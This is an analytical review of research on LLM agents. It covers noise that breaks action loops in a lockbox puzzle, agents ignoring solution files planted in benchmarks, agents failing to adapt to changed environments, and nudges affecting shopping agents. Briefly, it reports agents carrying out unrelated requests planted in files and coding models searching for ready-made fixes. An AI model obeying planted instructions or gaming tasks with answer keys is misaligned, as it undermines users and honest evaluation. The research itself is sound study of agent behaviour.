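Since the success rates were equal, the evidence favouring images is that o1 solved the box in fewer moves. It had solved the box in 80% of runs by move 11 with colour images and by move 15 with the exact list. The human-inspired procedure reached 80% by move 9. With ten runs, each of these figures depends on a single run, the eighth to succeed. Zenkri and Brock add that colour images were also ahead at most other success levels, which strengthens the evidence, but they give no measure of uncertainty for the difference. The true success rates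 could also differ substantially in either direction, because ten runs leave an interval of 49% to 94% around each observed rate.

Depth images produced the most misreadings but led to slower solutions than plain colour images, which is evidence against the idea that misreadings helped. The evidence is weak because the two misreading rates were close relative to their variation between runs, which was about 12 points for each. Zenkri and Brock do not know why depth images slowed the solutions, but suggest that depth added noise or drew the model's attention to irrelevant features.

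The comparison also has a confound. An image shows where the joints are on the panel, which a list of joints and positions leaves out. Their locations are useful because neighbouring joints are more likely to block each other, and Li and colleagues' robot used the distances between joints to decide which to try next. The images may therefore have given o1 a less accurate account of the joints' states but a better idea of the mechanism.

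A similar result in video games supports this explanation. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, gave models an image of the game, exact object coordinates, or both. In Breakout, GPT-4o scored 7.5 points with the image alone, 0 with coordinates alone and 13 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7, 3 and 12. If exact information were harmful in itself, adding it to the image should have lowered the score. The experiment used only two runs per setting, but the combination also did best in the two other Atari games.

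In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made text versions of four visual puzzles, using typed characters to preserve each scene's layout. GPT-5 was often three to four times as successful with text as with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two. On a matchstick-equation puzzle, all the models did better with images, probably because the typed characters distorted the digits. So exact text is not generally worse than an image for newer models, and their performance depends a good deal on what the text leaves out.

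### Reversed reports

Zenkri and Brock wanted to know whether misreadings could help without any visual cues, so they built a simulation with no images. The agent received a written description of the joints' states and chose a joint. The box itself behaved normally, but with a fixed probability the simulation reversed the reported outcome, so that a joint that had moved appeared not to have moved, or vice versa.

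The experiment covered seven probabilities, from 0% to 60% in steps of ten percentage points, with three batches of ten runs at each, for a total of 210 runs. With accurate reports (0%), the agent solved the box in 7 of 30 runs (23.3%). At 40%, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high, or roughly 20 of 30 runs. It fell at higher probabilities.

The agent in these runs used GPT-4o, because so many runs with o1 would have cost too much. Given exact information, o1 solved the physical box in eight of ten runs, while GPT-4o solved the simulated one in fewer than one in four. An agent that already succeeds 80% of the time has much less to gain from noise. Zenkri and Brock therefore present the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of the robot's results.

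The 95% interval is 12% to 41% for 7 successes in 30 runs and 49% to 81% for 20 in 30. If reversed reports made no difference, a gap this large between two groups of 30 would occur about 0.2% of the time. That figure is too low, because the 40% noise level was the best of six and nobody had predicted it. Multiplying by six, a cautious correction, still gives about 1%. Some benefit from noise is therefore hard to dismiss, at least for GPT-4o on this box.

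The size of the benefit is much less certain. The ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.7. The best of several results also tends to be partly luck, so a repeat at 40% noise would probably show a smaller gain. The data also don't establish which noise level is best. With 30 runs at each level, two success rates have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Zenkri and Brock fitted a quadratic curve to the results, but a quadratic would show a single peak even if success had levelled off between 30% and 50%, because it can have only one turning point.

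GPT-4o's success rate peaked when 40% of the reports were false. A report that is false this often carries at most 0.03 bits of information about what happened, compared with one bit for an accurate report of a move that was equally likely to succeed or fail. A report that is false half the time carries none. Unless later state descriptions corrected the false reports, GPT-4o did best when it could learn almost nothing from its observations about the effects of its moves. Zenkri and Brock warn that the higher success rate should not count as better reasoning.

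### How a false report can break a loop

While reading the runs, Zenkri and Brock noticed that the agent often repeated itself. For example, it might try A, then B, then C, and later repeat the same sequence. They define an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a run.

Counting loops takes care because they can overlap. In the run A B C A B C A, the sequence A B C occurs twice, and so does B C A. Adding both would count most moves twice. Zenkri and Brock therefore use a program that lists all the repeated sequences and chooses the set that covers the most moves without overlapping. Here it would choose the two occurrences of A B C, which cover six of the seven moves.

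With accurate reports, the average loop probability was about 80%. It fell by roughly a quarter, reaching its lowest value near 40% noise, then rose again. The correlation between loop probability and success rate was −0.69. Zenkri and Brock suggest that a false report gives the agent a new reason to try something else, because a failed attempt leaves the box unchanged and an accurate report would show the agent the same state again.

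A simple rule shows how this could work on the box described above. Suppose C starts on the right, and the agent tries A, B and C in order. If C moves, the agent supposes it has released the target and starts again at A. Only if C appears stuck does it try D before starting again. With accurate reports, C always moves, so the agent repeats A, B, C until its 20 moves run out and never touches D. One false report on the third move changes that:

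| Move | Joint | What happens | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Stuck | Stuck |
| 2 | B | Stuck | Stuck |
| 3 | C | Moves left, freeing D | Stuck (false) |
| 4 | D | Moves, freeing B | Moved |
| 5 | A | Stuck | Stuck |
| 6 | B | Moves | Moved |
| 7 | C | Moves right, freeing A | Moved |
| 8 | A | Moves, and the box opens | Moved |

The false report gave the agent a wrong belief about C but happened to lead it to a useful next move. False reports don't harm this agent because it never works out which joint blocks which. An agent that was working this out would have to reconcile its theory with the false claim that C was stuck, and enough such claims would ruin the theory. That could be why success fell again at the highest noise levels.

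This successful run still contains a loop by Zenkri and Brock's definition. The sequence A, B, C occurs on moves 1 to 3 and again on moves 5 to 7, which make up six of the eight moves. But B was stuck the first time and moved the second. Their measure is based only on which actions the agent chose, so it cannot distinguish pointless repetition from a sensible second attempt after something has changed.

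Stricter definitions can. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeat only if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation, so the second attempt at B would not count. *TIDE* (2026) defines a loop as the agent returning to an earlier state of its environment and then repeating the same cycle.

### What an agent could achieve without looking

Zenkri and Brock compare GPT-4o with itself at different noise levels but report no baseline for random moves, so it is hard to tell whether 23% is poor or 67% is good. Adding a random player to the simulation would take almost no computation because it needs no language model.

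A rough baseline can be calculated from the rules of the older box by tracking the probability of each of the eight possible arrangements of B, C and D after every move. A player that ignores every report and picks one of the four joints at random each time opens the box within 20 moves in about 31% of runs when C starts on the left, and in 23% when C starts on the right. A player that also ignores the reports but tries all four joints in a new random order in each of five rounds succeeds in about 58% or 55% of runs, depending on where C starts.

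| Player | Solved within 20 moves |
| --- | --- |
| Random joint each time (calculated) | 23% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, accurate reports | 23% |
| All four joints in shuffled rounds (calculated) | 55% to 58% |
| GPT-4o, 40% of reports reversed | about 67% |

If the newer box does follow these rules, GPT-4o with accurate reports did no better than random picks. With 40% of its reports reversed, it did about as well as a player that tries everything evenly and learns nothing, since 55% and 58% are well inside GPT-4o's interval of 49% to 81%. The noise may just have made GPT-4o try the joints more evenly. This also gives Zenkri and Brock's explanation some support, because spreading the moves evenly nearly doubles the success rate of a player that learns nothing.

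*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) shows how useful such a baseline can be. One of its comparison methods chose actions at random, dropped those that had repeatedly failed and reused those that had worked. It did better than two agents that relied on a language model to choose actions, one with a self-correction step. Both agents kept selecting wrong actions and never reached the goal.

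### Whether loops cause the failures

Zenkri and Brock changed the reports and measured both loops and success. They did not change the loops directly, so the correlation between loops and success is observational, even though the changes to the reports were experimental.

Run length could produce much of the correlation. A run ends when the box opens, so successful runs are often short, while every failed run lasts for 20 moves and has more chances to repeat a sequence. If each move is a random pick from four joints, some sequence of three occurs twice without overlapping in about 75% of 20-move runs, but in only about 8% of eight-move runs. Even a player that picks joints at random would therefore show a negative correlation between loops and success.

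The fall in loops at 40% noise could have come about in the same way. More runs succeeded at that level, so more ended early, and fewer loops may be a result of success rather than its cause. The 80% figure with accurate reports is also hard to interpret, because it could be the share of runs that contain a loop or the share of moves inside loops. Random picks over 20 moves would come close to 80% on the first measure but score much lower on the second, so only the second would show that GPT-4o was unusually repetitive.

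The problem also occurs in data-analysis agents. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), when the harness condensed GPT-5.5's memory to save space, the agent looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. The length of an uncondensed run on the same task predicted looping fairly well, while the agent's usual habits predicted it no better than chance.

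Zenkri and Brock could control for run length by counting loops only in, say, the first eight moves of runs that lasted at least that long. They could also shuffle the moves within each run and check whether the real order contains more loops than the shuffled one.

To test whether loops cause failure, researchers have to prevent them while keeping the observations accurate. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tool-use tasks. In the ordinary harness, 31% of the model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness prevented the model from writing a call that had already failed, the share fell to 8%, but the agent solved 42% of the tasks either way. Gumaan points out that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, so the model was probably too weak to use the steps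 it saved.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls had roughly the reverse effect. The agent solved 58% of the tasks, but repetition fell too little to distinguish from chance. At least in this model, success and repetition can change separately.

The Minecraft study points the other way. Its own method removes repeatedly failed actions from the language model's options and reuses actions that have worked. The agent succeeded in every episode with this method, while the same kind of agent without it never did. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that breaking repetition can matter a great deal when the model is otherwise able to do the task.

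Gumaan cites the Lockbox result as independent evidence that an agent's observations can hurt its performance, and proposes that the model is more likely to copy a failed call once it is in the record. Among four fixed candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. In a comparison with neutral messages, the presence of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect, and whether the message reported a failure made little difference.

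This mechanism fits the Lockbox simulation poorly. Zenkri and Brock changed the reported outcomes, while the agent's own choices presumably stayed in its record at every noise level. If copying were the main cause of the loops, reversing the reports should have made little difference. GPT-4o may respond to outcomes much more than Gumaan's models do, the largest of which had 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failure also does not always encourage repetition. According to *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), recording a failed move made the model less likely to play it if it had been about to do so, though the model still repeated many such moves.

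A simple, direct test on the Lockbox would have the harness give GPT-4o accurate reports but block attempts to move any joint that had failed since the last successful move. The block would lift after the next successful move, because a stuck joint may come free later. If success rose to about the level seen at 40% noise, loops would be a convincing explanation. If it stayed near 23%, the false reports must have helped in some other way.

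### Newer models

Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that their two models, both from OpenAI, were out of date by the time the study appeared. The study also used a single physical layout, although they mention simulated experiments with varied layouts that gave preliminary evidence of the same behaviour. Their human-inspired procedure stands in for people, who might make different errors or use different strategies on this box.

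Some newer models seem to loop much less on short puzzles, which would leave less looping for noise to correct. *TIDE* measured the share of actions that agents spent repeating the same cycle in five environments. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the share was 63% for Mistral-7B and 32% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most 0.2% in every environment. Progress tended to be slower on tasks with more looping, but many tasks with little looping also went badly. Large, recent models can still loop, as gpt-oss-120b did for more than 9% of its actions in two of the environments.

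Other work offers slight evidence that noise can help by accident. Baghel and Chopra added random errors to the coordinates they gave to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Most scores fell, but Claude's average in Space Invaders rose from 53 points with exact coordinates to 88 at the second-highest noise level, then dropped to 52 at the highest. They note that results in this game are erratic because the screen is so full of aliens that even random shots score. Their agents also chose each move without any record of earlier ones, so a false observation could not have helped by breaking up a remembered sequence.

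*CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of how well models read physics data, describes one question on which a little more noise moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from a completely wrong answer to a less wrong one. Still more noise made its answers look random. The researchers guess, much as Zenkri and Brock do, that a small disturbance may stop the model from relying on a bad shortcut. But this was a single question with no sequence of actions, and none of these studies repeats the experiment with reversed reports.

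## Leaving the answer where the agent will see it

In the Lockbox simulation, GPT-4o did best when the reports about its moves carried almost no information, which raises the question of how much agents use what they observe. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by adding information instead of spoiling it. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it during ordinary work, then recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it acted on it. On two of the three benchmarks, the agents almost never acted on it.

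### Solution injection

When researchers change an ordinary fact and the agent carries on as before, it may have a good reason. It may know the fact from another source, or its plan may not depend on it. These reasons are less likely to explain why an agent ignores a complete solution to its task. If observations change the agent's plans, a complete solution should change them and greatly increase the success rate.

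Engländer and colleagues call the method solution injection. They say it measures environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant.

The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as system administration and data processing, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bugs in public software projects. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday chores, such as messaging friends, by issuing commands to simulated apps. For the first two, the researchers added a file called solution.sh to the folder where the agent works. For AppWorld, they added a command to the help listing and described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

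The agent attempted each task ten times. Discovery@k is the probability that the solution's file name or description appears in the agent's context in at least one of k attempts. Interaction@k is the probability that the agent reads, runs or calls the solution in at least one of k attempts. With n attempts at a task, c of which include an interaction, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

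where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n without replacement, all lack an interaction. The researchers average the estimate over all tasks, and compute discovery@k in the same way from the number of attempts with a discovery.

Suppose the agent interacts with the solution in 3 of 10 attempts. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 2, there are 45 pairs of attempts, and 21 of them contain no interaction, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51. This method gives slightly low results on average because 0.7 is an estimate.

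On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an interaction@1 of 37.1% and an interaction@10 of 82.5%. On most tasks, it opened the file in at least one attempt but often left it closed in others, so the task alone does not determine whether the agent opens the file.

### Seeing the solution and using it

The table shows discovery@1 and interaction@1 for gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers trained on terminal tasks. The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1.

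| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | Interacted, if seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
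| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.54% of runs and called it in 0.53%. These percentages are consistent with 57 tasks attempted ten times each, in which case the counts would be 556 and 3 out of 570 runs.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that, in most runs, even well-configured agents ignore the solutions they discover. That is true of gpt-oss-120b on all three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models used the solution in most of the runs where they saw it.

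The prompts affect both columns. The AppWorld prompt requires the agent to run the help command before anything else, so a discovery rate near 100% reveals little about exploration. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt instructs the agent that it "must investigate every file" it has discovered before starting the task. The agent that scored 37.1% had therefore been told to open the file, which makes the failure more striking but also partly a failure to follow instructions.

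"Saw the solution" also has two meanings. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the agent usually saw a file name in a listing, and it didn't see the solution unless it opened the file. On AppWorld, the agent saw a description of exactly what the command would return, so AppWorld is the strongest case of the three. But the command was one of about a dozen entries. In one run, gpt-oss-120b listed the available apps in its reasoning, with "solution" between the notes app and the bill-splitting app, and went straight on to the phone commands.

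The researchers counted an interaction whenever a command contained text such as "solution.sh" or "cli solution". So a command that deleted the file would count, but one that printed every file in the folder without naming them might not.

### Small gains in success

The success rate of gpt-oss-120b rose when the solution was added, by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench (from 44.5% to 55.9%), 2.6 on AppWorld (from 40.5% to 43.1%) and 1.0 on SWE-Bench (from 45.9% to 46.9%). Engländer and colleagues write that the gains correlate with the interaction rates, but AppWorld had a larger gain than SWE-Bench despite a lower interaction rate. The AppWorld gain is about 15 additional successes in 570 runs, and the agent called the command in only three of those runs, so most of the gain has to be chance.

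On SWE-Bench, by contrast, the puzzle is why success didn't rise more. If the agent had used the solution in 17.4% of runs, and would otherwise have solved those tasks at its usual rate, success could have risen by about 9 points. Perhaps the agent mostly opened the file on tasks it could already solve, or read the file without following it. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 76.2% to 85.8%, so the solutions probably helped with some tasks it couldn't otherwise solve.

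### Tools, effort, prompts and training

The researchers first varied the set of tools. On SWE-Bench, agents worked with either bash (the standard command line) alone or bash and a dedicated file-editing tool. The comparison covered two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent, and a version of Command A trained on software repairs. All rates below are for tasks with the solution present.

| Model and harness | Success, bash only | Success, with editor | Interaction, bash only | Interaction, with editor |
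| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9% | 50.9% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0% | 48.6% | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| Command A, Terminus | 42.7% | 44.6% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2% | 35.2% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The editor raised success and lowered interaction in all four comparisons. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editing tool follow habits they learned with it and start editing before exploring their environment. Command A had never encountered the editor in the researchers' own training, so they suspect that the habit predates that training.

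Another possible explanation is that agents look around more when they are struggling. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original tasks with the editor and 5.8% without it. The timing is somewhat at odds with this explanation. Agents that opened the solution typically did so at step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it. Both steps were in the first quarter of the run, when few agents would have been stuck for long.

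More reasoning effort had the clearest effect. On Terminal-Bench, the probability that gpt-oss-120b interacted with a solution it had discovered was 17.65% at low effort, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On SWE-Bench, interaction@1 rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, partly because the agent discovered far more of the solutions. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero.

The solution raised success on Terminal-Bench by 12.2 points at low effort, 20.4 at medium and 11.4 at high, so its benefit did not follow the same pattern. The low-effort gain is odd because the agent interacted with the solution in only 11.1% of runs, which could add at most 11.1 points even if every one had turned from a failure into a success. Either chance added to the gain, or the text search missed some uses.

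With the plainest prompt, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised the rate to 29.3%, and adding an instruction to be curious raised it to 30.1%. Ordering it to investigate every file raised the rate to 37.1%. This last prompt also gave the highest success rate when no solution was present, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the plainest prompt.

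Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that curiosity and ordinary performance go together. This is weak evidence, because reading the supplied files helps with ordinary tasks whether or not it makes an agent more alert to surprises. Their results with tools are also evidence against the link.

To study the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Command A on successful runs by gpt-oss-120b, one on a broad range of terminal tasks and the other only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but had a lower interaction@10 (26.9% against 41.5%). The researchers repeated each training run three times, and every broadly trained model had a higher interaction@10 than every narrowly trained one.

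The researchers also argue that narrow training makes an agent try fewer kinds of solution, because the broad version overtook the narrow one when each had ten attempts. On AppWorld that lead was 69.0% to about 67%, little more than one task, so I don't put much weight on it. The choice of training runs may matter more, because the researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task. This tends to remove detours and could itself have taught the models not to look around. The researchers later tried three kinds of training meant to encourage investigation, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared during a run, but none raised the interaction rate.

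### Overlooked, distrusted or off limits

An agent might leave a solution unused because it didn't register the solution, suspected a trap, or thought that using it would be cheating. Only the first would be a lack of curiosity. An agent that thinks "this looks like the answer key, and I was asked to do the work" has understood what it observed.

gpt-oss-120b is able to find and use the solution. When prompted to find and run the solution file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks. When the prompt contained the solution itself, it solved 76.3%.

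To look for distrust, the researchers took runs where the agent found the solution but never interacted with it, and had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 gave suspicion as its reason for not interacting with the solution. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. The researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and found the quoted evidence correct each time.

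The paper's discussion describes agents as proceeding "as if the observation never occurred". For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, that description fits only half of the cases. In 44.6% of cases, the agent mentioned the solution without planning to look at it, and in another 4.9% it stated a preference for its own approach. An agent's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what affected its choice, so an agent that doesn't mention a file may still have noticed it.

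The judge also had no category for agents that declined the solution because they thought using it would be cheating. Agents that gave this reason would probably have ended up under "prefers its own approach", which accounted for at most 4.9% for any model and benchmark, so stated objections of this kind were rare. An agent that objected without saying so would have been counted as silent.

The renamed files are better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was named README.md, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. The name README.md doesn't suggest a trap or an answer key, so if the agent had been avoiding solution.sh because it was suspicious of the file or thought using it was wrong, renaming it should have raised the rate. The rates could still match by coincidence if the agent left the two files alone for different reasons.

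On SWE-Bench, a file whose name announced the solution to "this specific task" and ended in "read this first" did no better than files with plainer names, at 7.0% compared with 8.4%. An agent could hardly overlook such a name, though it might find it suspicious. AppWorld had no renamed version. The gap is widest there, and the agent knew what the solution command would return before calling it. The AppWorld prompt also describes the job as writing code to interact with apps, so an agent could reasonably have thought the command was outside its instructions.

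In harder versions of the Terminal-Bench test, splitting the solution across two files made no difference. When the researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint explaining how to decrypt it, interaction fell to 19.6% and success to 37.9%, below the agent's 44.5% with no solution present. The agent may have lost time following the hint.

In the most informative condition, the harness added a message when the file first appeared, asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Interaction with the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, so the agent had missed the file's relevance in some runs without the message. But if the agent saw the file about as often as before, it still left the file alone in roughly a third of the runs where it saw it, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

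### A condition that would separate them

The instruction to run the file both pointed the agent to the solution and gave it permission to use it. A better experiment would vary these separately. The researcher could add one general sentence to the task, without mentioning any solution, and compare its effect with that of a neutral sentence of the same length. One version would tell the agent that it may reuse any finished work it finds, and another would tell it that the project's maintainers wrote and checked every file and command.

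The researcher could also copy some runs at the moment the solution appears and ask the agent, in the copies only, which of the things it has seen would help with the task.

| Reason for leaving the solution alone | Permission to reuse work | Assurance about the source | Question in a copied run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not register it | Little change | Little change | Often fails to name it |
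| Distrusted it | Little change | More interaction | Names it, with doubts |
| Took it for cheating | More interaction | Little change | Names it |

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), language models read 64 invented radiology reports that mentioned a lung nodule and a life-threatening second finding. GPT-4o reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reports the finding when asked for all significant findings, which rules out inability to recognise it as the cause.

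The control is limited because a direct question can make the model go back to a line that had not influenced it before. The same limit would apply to agents. A correct answer would show that the information was available to the agent, but not that the agent had noticed it at the time, so most of the evidence would have to come from the two added sentences.

A fourth explanation is that an agent with a workable plan doesn't need a solution. Testing this requires information that the agent can't complete the task without.

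### Newer agents and necessary information

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) ran nearly that test on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They took 89 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, removed a necessary detail from the instructions and placed it in a file or command output that agents would normally read. They put an unrelated request, such as saving the computer's kernel version to a file, next to the detail. They considered only tasks that the agent could solve with full instructions and runs in which the detail had appeared.

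Success in those runs ranged from 57% for GPT-5.4 nano to 85% for GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 77%. These figures probably understate how often the agents used the detail, since an agent could use it and still fail for other reasons. The more common fault was carrying out the unrelated request as well, which GPT-5.5 did in 73% of the runs where it saw one and Claude Opus 4.7 did in 6%. These results are evidence against a general habit of ignoring the environment. But the models were newer and the information was necessary, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

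Newer models do not seem to avoid ready-made answers either. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every recent coding model it tested searched for an existing fix on hard tasks, even though there was none to find. None of these studies repeats solution injection on a newer model.

Agents still sometimes fail to use what they see when the environment contradicts their plan. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed something a successful strategy relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, while keeping the task solvable. On one set of 140 tasks, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 78.6% to 29.4% for gpt-oss-120b. When the instructions disclosed the change, the seven models tested recovered 72% of the lost success on average.

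Singh and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to judge how far each run got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something had changed in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, which also helped create the tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks it had solved at least once. Even so, failing to notice the change cannot explain Grok-4.20's drop from about 80% to 47%.

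More reasoning helped less consistently than in the solution-injection experiments. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the loss caused by the changed environment fell from 44.0 to 32.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 52.8 to 48.9 for gpt-oss-120b. The loss grew slightly for Kimi-2.6.

Smaller models show even more plainly that an agent can register information and not use it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents labelled their own search results and were usually right when they called them useless. Yet after five such labels in a row, most of the models rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on fewer than 1% of questions.

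*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reverses the manipulation by withholding a decisive record from three agents. This made them 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs.

Agents that search the web often fail before they see the answer. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight recent models on public figures who had recently died. They either asked directly whether the person was still alive or asked for a list of people to invite to an event for which that person was an obvious choice. At high reasoning effort, the models almost always answered the direct question correctly. Accuracy on the indirect question was a median of 27.5 points lower, mostly because the agents never checked whether the person was alive. Solution injection would miss this failure because it puts the information where the agent will see it.

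"Curiosity" may be the wrong word for what Engländer and colleagues measured. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve it for systems that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they act, and choose actions for what they expect to learn. An agent could score 100% on Interaction@k without doing any of this if it routinely opened every file it encountered and the file containing the answer was among them.

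## Shopping and cooperation choices when one fact is changed

Engländer and colleagues could plant a solution because each of their tasks had one, but many decisions that people hand to agents have no single solution. An agent asked to buy toothpaste can complete the task with either of two ordinary tubes, so its success rate doesn't show whether it always picks the one with the higher rating or the one it saw last. To find out, researchers change one fact about a product and measure how often the choice changes. They need a further standard, such as what the user wanted, to judge whether the resulting pattern of choices is good or bad.

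### A shop that researchers can rewrite

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, run behavioural tests with ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, changes the text as the researchers specified, and passes the result to the agent. If the site sends the observation o, the agent receives I(o), where I is the researchers' change. The site stays the same, so the researchers don't have to build a copy of it.

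The experiments took place in a mock online shop. The agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. It read the pages as text, without pictures, and took notes as it went. A trial ended when the agent put something in the cart or had taken ten actions.

The researchers combined 50 pairs of similar products with ten cues and three conditions: no cue, a cue on one product, or the same cue on the other. Each cue was a sentence under the product's title, which behavioural economists would call a nudge. Some cited experts ("Wirecutter's top pick") or popularity ("a best seller"), and others mentioned a limited edition or a saving. Two were negative, such as one saying that a newer version existed.

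This makes 1,500 trials for each of 17 models. The researchers ran the full set in three versions, for 76,500 trials, and further experiments brought the total above 80,000. They also recruited 30 people online, who each made 50 choices, covering the 1,500 trials of the first version.

These totals overstate the evidence about prices and ratings, because each version has only 50 pairs and an agent saw each pair 30 times.

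### Effects in percentage points

Cherep and colleagues estimated the effects with a linear probability model, which treats the probability of choosing a product as a sum. A version with two factors is

P(chosen) = α + β₁·cheaper + β₂·cued

Here "cheaper" is 1 for the cheaper product and 0 for the other, and "cued" is 1 for the product with the cue. The term α is the same for both products in a trial and makes their probabilities add up to 100%.

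Suppose β₁ is 30 percentage points and β₂ is 20. If only the prices differ, the agent picks the cheaper product 65% of the time and the more expensive one 35%, a difference of 30 points. If the more expensive product has the cue, the agent picks the cheaper one 55% of the time. If the cheaper product has the cue, the agent picks it 75% of the time. An effect of 100 points would mean that a single factor decided every choice.

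Adding the estimated effects together can produce impossible probabilities. For OpenAI's o3, the effects of higher rating, lower price, a cue and being viewed first add up to 114 points, so a product with all four advantages would have a 107% chance of being chosen. The researchers' full model partly avoids this problem by letting the effect of one factor depend on the others. They also fitted a logit model, whose probabilities always stay between 0 and 100%, and its estimates correlated with the linear ones at about 0.93.

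### Ratings, prices and cues

In the first version, the products kept their original prices and ratings. For the second, the researchers selected new pairs with equal ratings. For the third, they kept those pairs and used ABxLab to rewrite the prices so that these were equal too. The table shows the effects in percentage points for seven of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Formerly cheaper, both equal | Cue | Cue, both equal |
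| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | −11.7 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −3.6 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −10.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −6.3 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
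| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | – | 9.9 | – |

Fourteen of the 17 models were more than 30 percentage points more likely to select a product with a higher rating. This version kept the original ratings, so the difference may include the effect of other advantages of well-rated products, such as a familiar brand or a clearer description.

The evidence on price is better. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper product about 97% of the time. When ABxLab made the prices of the same pairs equal, the formerly cheaper product lost its advantage for every model. The agents must therefore have responded to the price on the page and not to some other feature that cheap products share.

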